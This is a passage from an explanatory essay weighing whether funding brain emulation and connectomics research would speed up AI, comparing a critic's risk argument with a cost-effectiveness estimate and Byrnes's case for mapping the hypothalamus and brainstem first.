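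Supporters of emulation take the concern seriously too. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, a workshop account from Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, the neuroscientist Randal Koene raises the possibility that brain research could reveal the insight that makes superintelligence possible. He weighs this against the hope that emulation would let people keep up with AI.

In 2026 a critic argued that emulation research is harmful by default, because AI developers would use partial emulations before anyone had a complete one. A complete emulation might be very valuable because it would have human values from the start, but the research becomes dangerous earlier, as soon as it produces something useful. A programme that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would therefore do harm, and most programmes that made real progress would stop in that range.

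One remedy is to keep the discoveries secret, but the critic doubts that a project large enough to emulate a brain could do so for many years. Another is to copy only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out how its connections change. This would avoid revealing how the brain learns, but the emulation would behave like a person for perhaps half a minute and then fail to form a memory or a new idea. It would be of little use for anything that language models can't already do.

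A different analysis from 2026 concluded that the danger is tiny. It first estimated how much neuroscience contributes to AI progress, and settled on about 3%. It then estimated that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the kinds of neuroscience that matter for AI. Multiplying the two gives the effect of spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI arrives:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

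On these figures, the money would bring AGI forward by less than a day. With less favourable assumptions the answer is about four days.

The analysis also includes a scenario in which neuroscience has a 20% chance per decade of making a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. If the relevant research costs $15 billion over that decade, $100 million pays for about 0.7% of it and has roughly a 1 in 750 chance of causing the discovery. The average effect is still only about two and a half days, but a funder might reasonably care more about the small chance of speeding up AI by five years.

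The critic could also object that the 7% figure assumes a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than a dollar spent on similar neuroscience. The critic thinks emulation research targets the mechanisms that ordinary neuroscience is slow to reach. If emulation research were ten times as useful to AI developers per dollar, the estimate would rise to about eight days, and if it were 100 times as useful, to nearly three months. Neuroscience has supplied AI with few components, which supports the lower figures, though the critic doubts that this record is much of a guide to research that gets further.

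The same analysis also gives reasons to doubt the benefits. By its estimate, a human emulation would arrive at least six months after AGI, and more likely over a year after, even with AGI's help. Each emulation would need around 20,000 of the advanced chips that AI companies used in 2023 and 2024, at a cost of about $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and AI would probably be cheaper still. Emulated people could hardly supervise AI during its most dangerous period if they arrived afterwards and cost that much. The two analyses therefore give funders opposite reasons not to fund emulation research, one that it is too dangerous and the other that it is too ineffective.

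They leave more room for connectomics, which maps the brain's wiring without trying to run it. In 2023 Byrnes argued for funding it, even though he wants researchers to discover the cortex's learning method as late as possible. A map of an adult cortex mostly records what the animal has learned. It shows only indirectly how the animal learned it, much as a trained language model's weights don't directly show how it was trained. Neuroscientists have also published a vast number of papers on the cortex, so he expects better maps to add little.

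He expects maps to help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up most of the steering part of the brain in his model. Many of their circuits have no link to a well-known disease, so nobody has studied them. Mapping them, preferably with labels for the neuropeptides each cell releases and responds to, could help developers understand human social instincts before they build a brain-like learner. A complete map of the human brain would also keep emulation possible. If researchers already had one when they understood how the brain learns, emulations might arrive soon after brain-like AI instead of decades later.

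A funder can't fully control how other people use this technology, because a microscope that maps the hypothalamus will map the cortex just as well. Researchers interested in AI mostly prefer the cortex, as IARPA did when it paid for MICrONS. That programme is also the best available test of Byrnes's claim that maps of the cortex reveal little about how it learns, and it supports him in that it has not produced a widely used learning algorithm. A funder who accepts his argument could reduce the remaining risk by paying for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first, and by leaving others to study how cortical synapses change.
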